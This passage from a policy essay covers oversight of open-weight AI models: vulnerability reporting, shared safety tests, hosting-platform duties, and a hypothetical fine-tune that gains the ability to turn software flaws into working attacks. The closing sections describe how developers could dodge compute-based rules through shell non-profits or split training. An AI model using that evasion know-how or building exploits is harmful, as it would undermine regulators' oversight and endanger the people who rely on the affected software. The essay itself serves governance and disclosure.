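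The Cyber Resilience Act offers better protection. Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability, a threat or a near miss to the EU's cybersecurity agency or a national response team. The recipients must keep the information confidential, and reporting alone can't increase the person's liability or create new duties for them, although the police can still investigate crimes. It is unclear whether a model's hacking ability would count, but a developer could perhaps report it as a threat to the products the model can attack. An AI agreement could copy these protections and state that they cover dangerous abilities.

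### Testing that small groups can afford

The New Delhi Declaration recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* describes it as voluntary and non-binding. The OECD, Mozilla, Mistral, the UK AI Security Institute and others invited developers to submit open-source tools for measuring safety and security by the end of March 2026. The organisers promised to list the chosen tools in an OECD catalogue and use them to shape the commons.

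Testing is one of the few parts of the summit process that open communities can help build directly. But even with free tools, someone has to pay for chips and for a specialist who can tell whether a high score is real. Open communities could offer a short public test for everyone, and government institutes could keep harder private tests, like CAISI's, for models that do surprisingly well.

Some funding models already exist for ordinary software. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) examines which projects a government-backed agency and a non-profit foundation considered important enough to support. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets the Commission create voluntary security certificates for open-source software. Public bodies or companies that use the software could pay for these certificates. The same arrangement would suit AI, because a company that builds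 a product on a volunteer's model has a good reason to pay for testing the model.

Getting governments to share the costs may be difficult. On the last day of the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios of the White House said the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to Computer Weekly. A shared collection of tests needs much less agreement than a global regulator, but somebody still has to maintain the tests.

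### Duties on hosting platforms

Hosting platforms could do the most with the least effort from volunteers. Besides recording each derivative's parent model, a platform could ask whether the uploader ran the shared test, and briefly keep a file private if a testing institute requested it. Hugging Face already helps with FLARE-AI and SAFE, so it has shown some willingness to handle reports.

The Cyber Resilience Act gives little guidance here, because storing files doesn't by itself make a site a distributor. An AI agreement would have to go further, and it would have to cover ModelScope as well as Hugging Face, since a rule that applied only to Hugging Face would encourage people to upload elsewhere. A platform should also have to give reasons for holding back a file and allow an appeal, or it could use safety as an excuse to remove models that somebody dislikes.

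### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, a four-member non-profit in Lisbon downloads a medium-sized Qwen model and trains it further to repair old hospital software. The members rent eight chips for a weekend, which costs about $770 at $2 per chip-hour. In testing, the new version often turns the flaws it finds into working attacks, which the original model rarely did.

The group has not yet published anything. Today it would probably not have to report to anyone, because it used far too little computation to become a provider under the AI Act, the steward rules are not yet in force, and no attacker has exploited anything. If the members wanted to report anyway, they would have to work out whom to contact themselves.

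Under the arrangement above, they would run the shared test on both versions, see the difference and delay the upload. They would then tell different people different things:

| Recipient | What the group would report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The parent model, the training method, both sets of scores, who has copies, and secure access to the weights |
| Alibaba | The scores, and a warning that a little training brings out the ability |
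| Hugging Face | A warning to watch for similar derivatives, without the method |
| Makers of the hospital software | The particular flaws in their own programs |
| The public | Nothing until the review ends, then a short account |

The group should not send the full report to everyone, because each extra copy of the training method makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI could handle part of the work, but Alibaba isn't among its named partners, so the group would have to write to the company separately.

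The UK AI Security Institute estimated that one long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. At that rate, the computing for ten attempts with each version would cost about $24. Expert time would cost far more, because experts would have to check that the attacks work and compare the model with others that people can already download. The AI Office should pay for that time, perhaps with money from companies that build on open models. The group would contribute its own time and pay for the short test.

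The review also needs a deadline. Z.ai gave itself two weeks for GLM-5.3, and a similar limit seems fair for a much smaller model. If officials found that existing open models were equally capable, the group could publish with a clear warning. If the new model was much more capable, officials could ask the group to offer it only to hospitals and security teams. In a voluntary agreement the group's members could still refuse, but they would have seen the evidence first.

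Things would be harder if they had discovered the ability a week after publishing. Hugging Face could stop further downloads and warn people who had made new versions, and the software makers could speed up their repairs, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

### Would large companies speak for everyone?

This is a serious risk, and the drafting of SAFE shows how it could happen. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat were among the members that prepared the first version. Anyone may now comment on it, but people who respond to a draft usually have less influence than those who chose its structure. The Linux Foundation rightly says that no single company or industry should control the findings. A few reserved, paid seats for volunteers and non-profits would make that aim more believable.

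Companies and volunteers share some interests. Both would oppose a ban on open weights, and a volunteer might welcome Nvidia's help in fighting one. Their interests differ on who pays for tests and who is liable for a derivative. A large company might happily accept a reporting duty that it could meet with one employee but that a four-person group could not meet at all. The foundations that negotiated the Cyber Resilience Act obtained protection for individuals, so an organisation can defend people who don't take part in the negotiations. It is more likely to do so if those people can see what it asked for.

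### Anonymous developers

Some people would still publish models under false names and ignore every request, however many seats or free tests were offered. Joseph Thacker's prediction about developers in basements would remain true of them.

Inclusion could still reduce the number of anonymous developers. Some stay anonymous because they fear lawsuits or paperwork, and a few of them might use a channel that accepted pseudonyms and came with a promise not to increase their liability. Hosting platforms can also test or hold back a file without knowing who uploaded it. The best protection against someone who wants to cause harm comes earlier, when the original developer tests how the weights could be misused and decides whether to release them.

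### Lighter duties and evasion

If non-profits had fewer duties than companies, a company could set up a non-profit to publish its models, or ask an employee to upload them from a private account. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this. A non-profit's work counts as non-commercial only if all its earnings after costs go to non-profit aims, and free software can count as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other products. Officials look at who controls the release and who profits, so releasing a model through someone else's account shouldn't help a company much.

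For AI models, the better defence is to make the strictest duties depend on capability alone. A shell organisation would then gain nothing by publishing a dangerous model, because it would have to meet the same testing requirements as its parent company. Only models that had done poorly on the dangerous tasks would get lighter treatment, whoever made them.

Developers could also stay under the AI Act's one-third threshold by dividing the work. Four groups could each add training worth 30% of the original computation, one after another, and together use more computation than the first developer. A rule based on test scores would catch the change at whichever step the dangerous ability appeared, as long as each group compared its model with the original as well as with the version it had downloaded.
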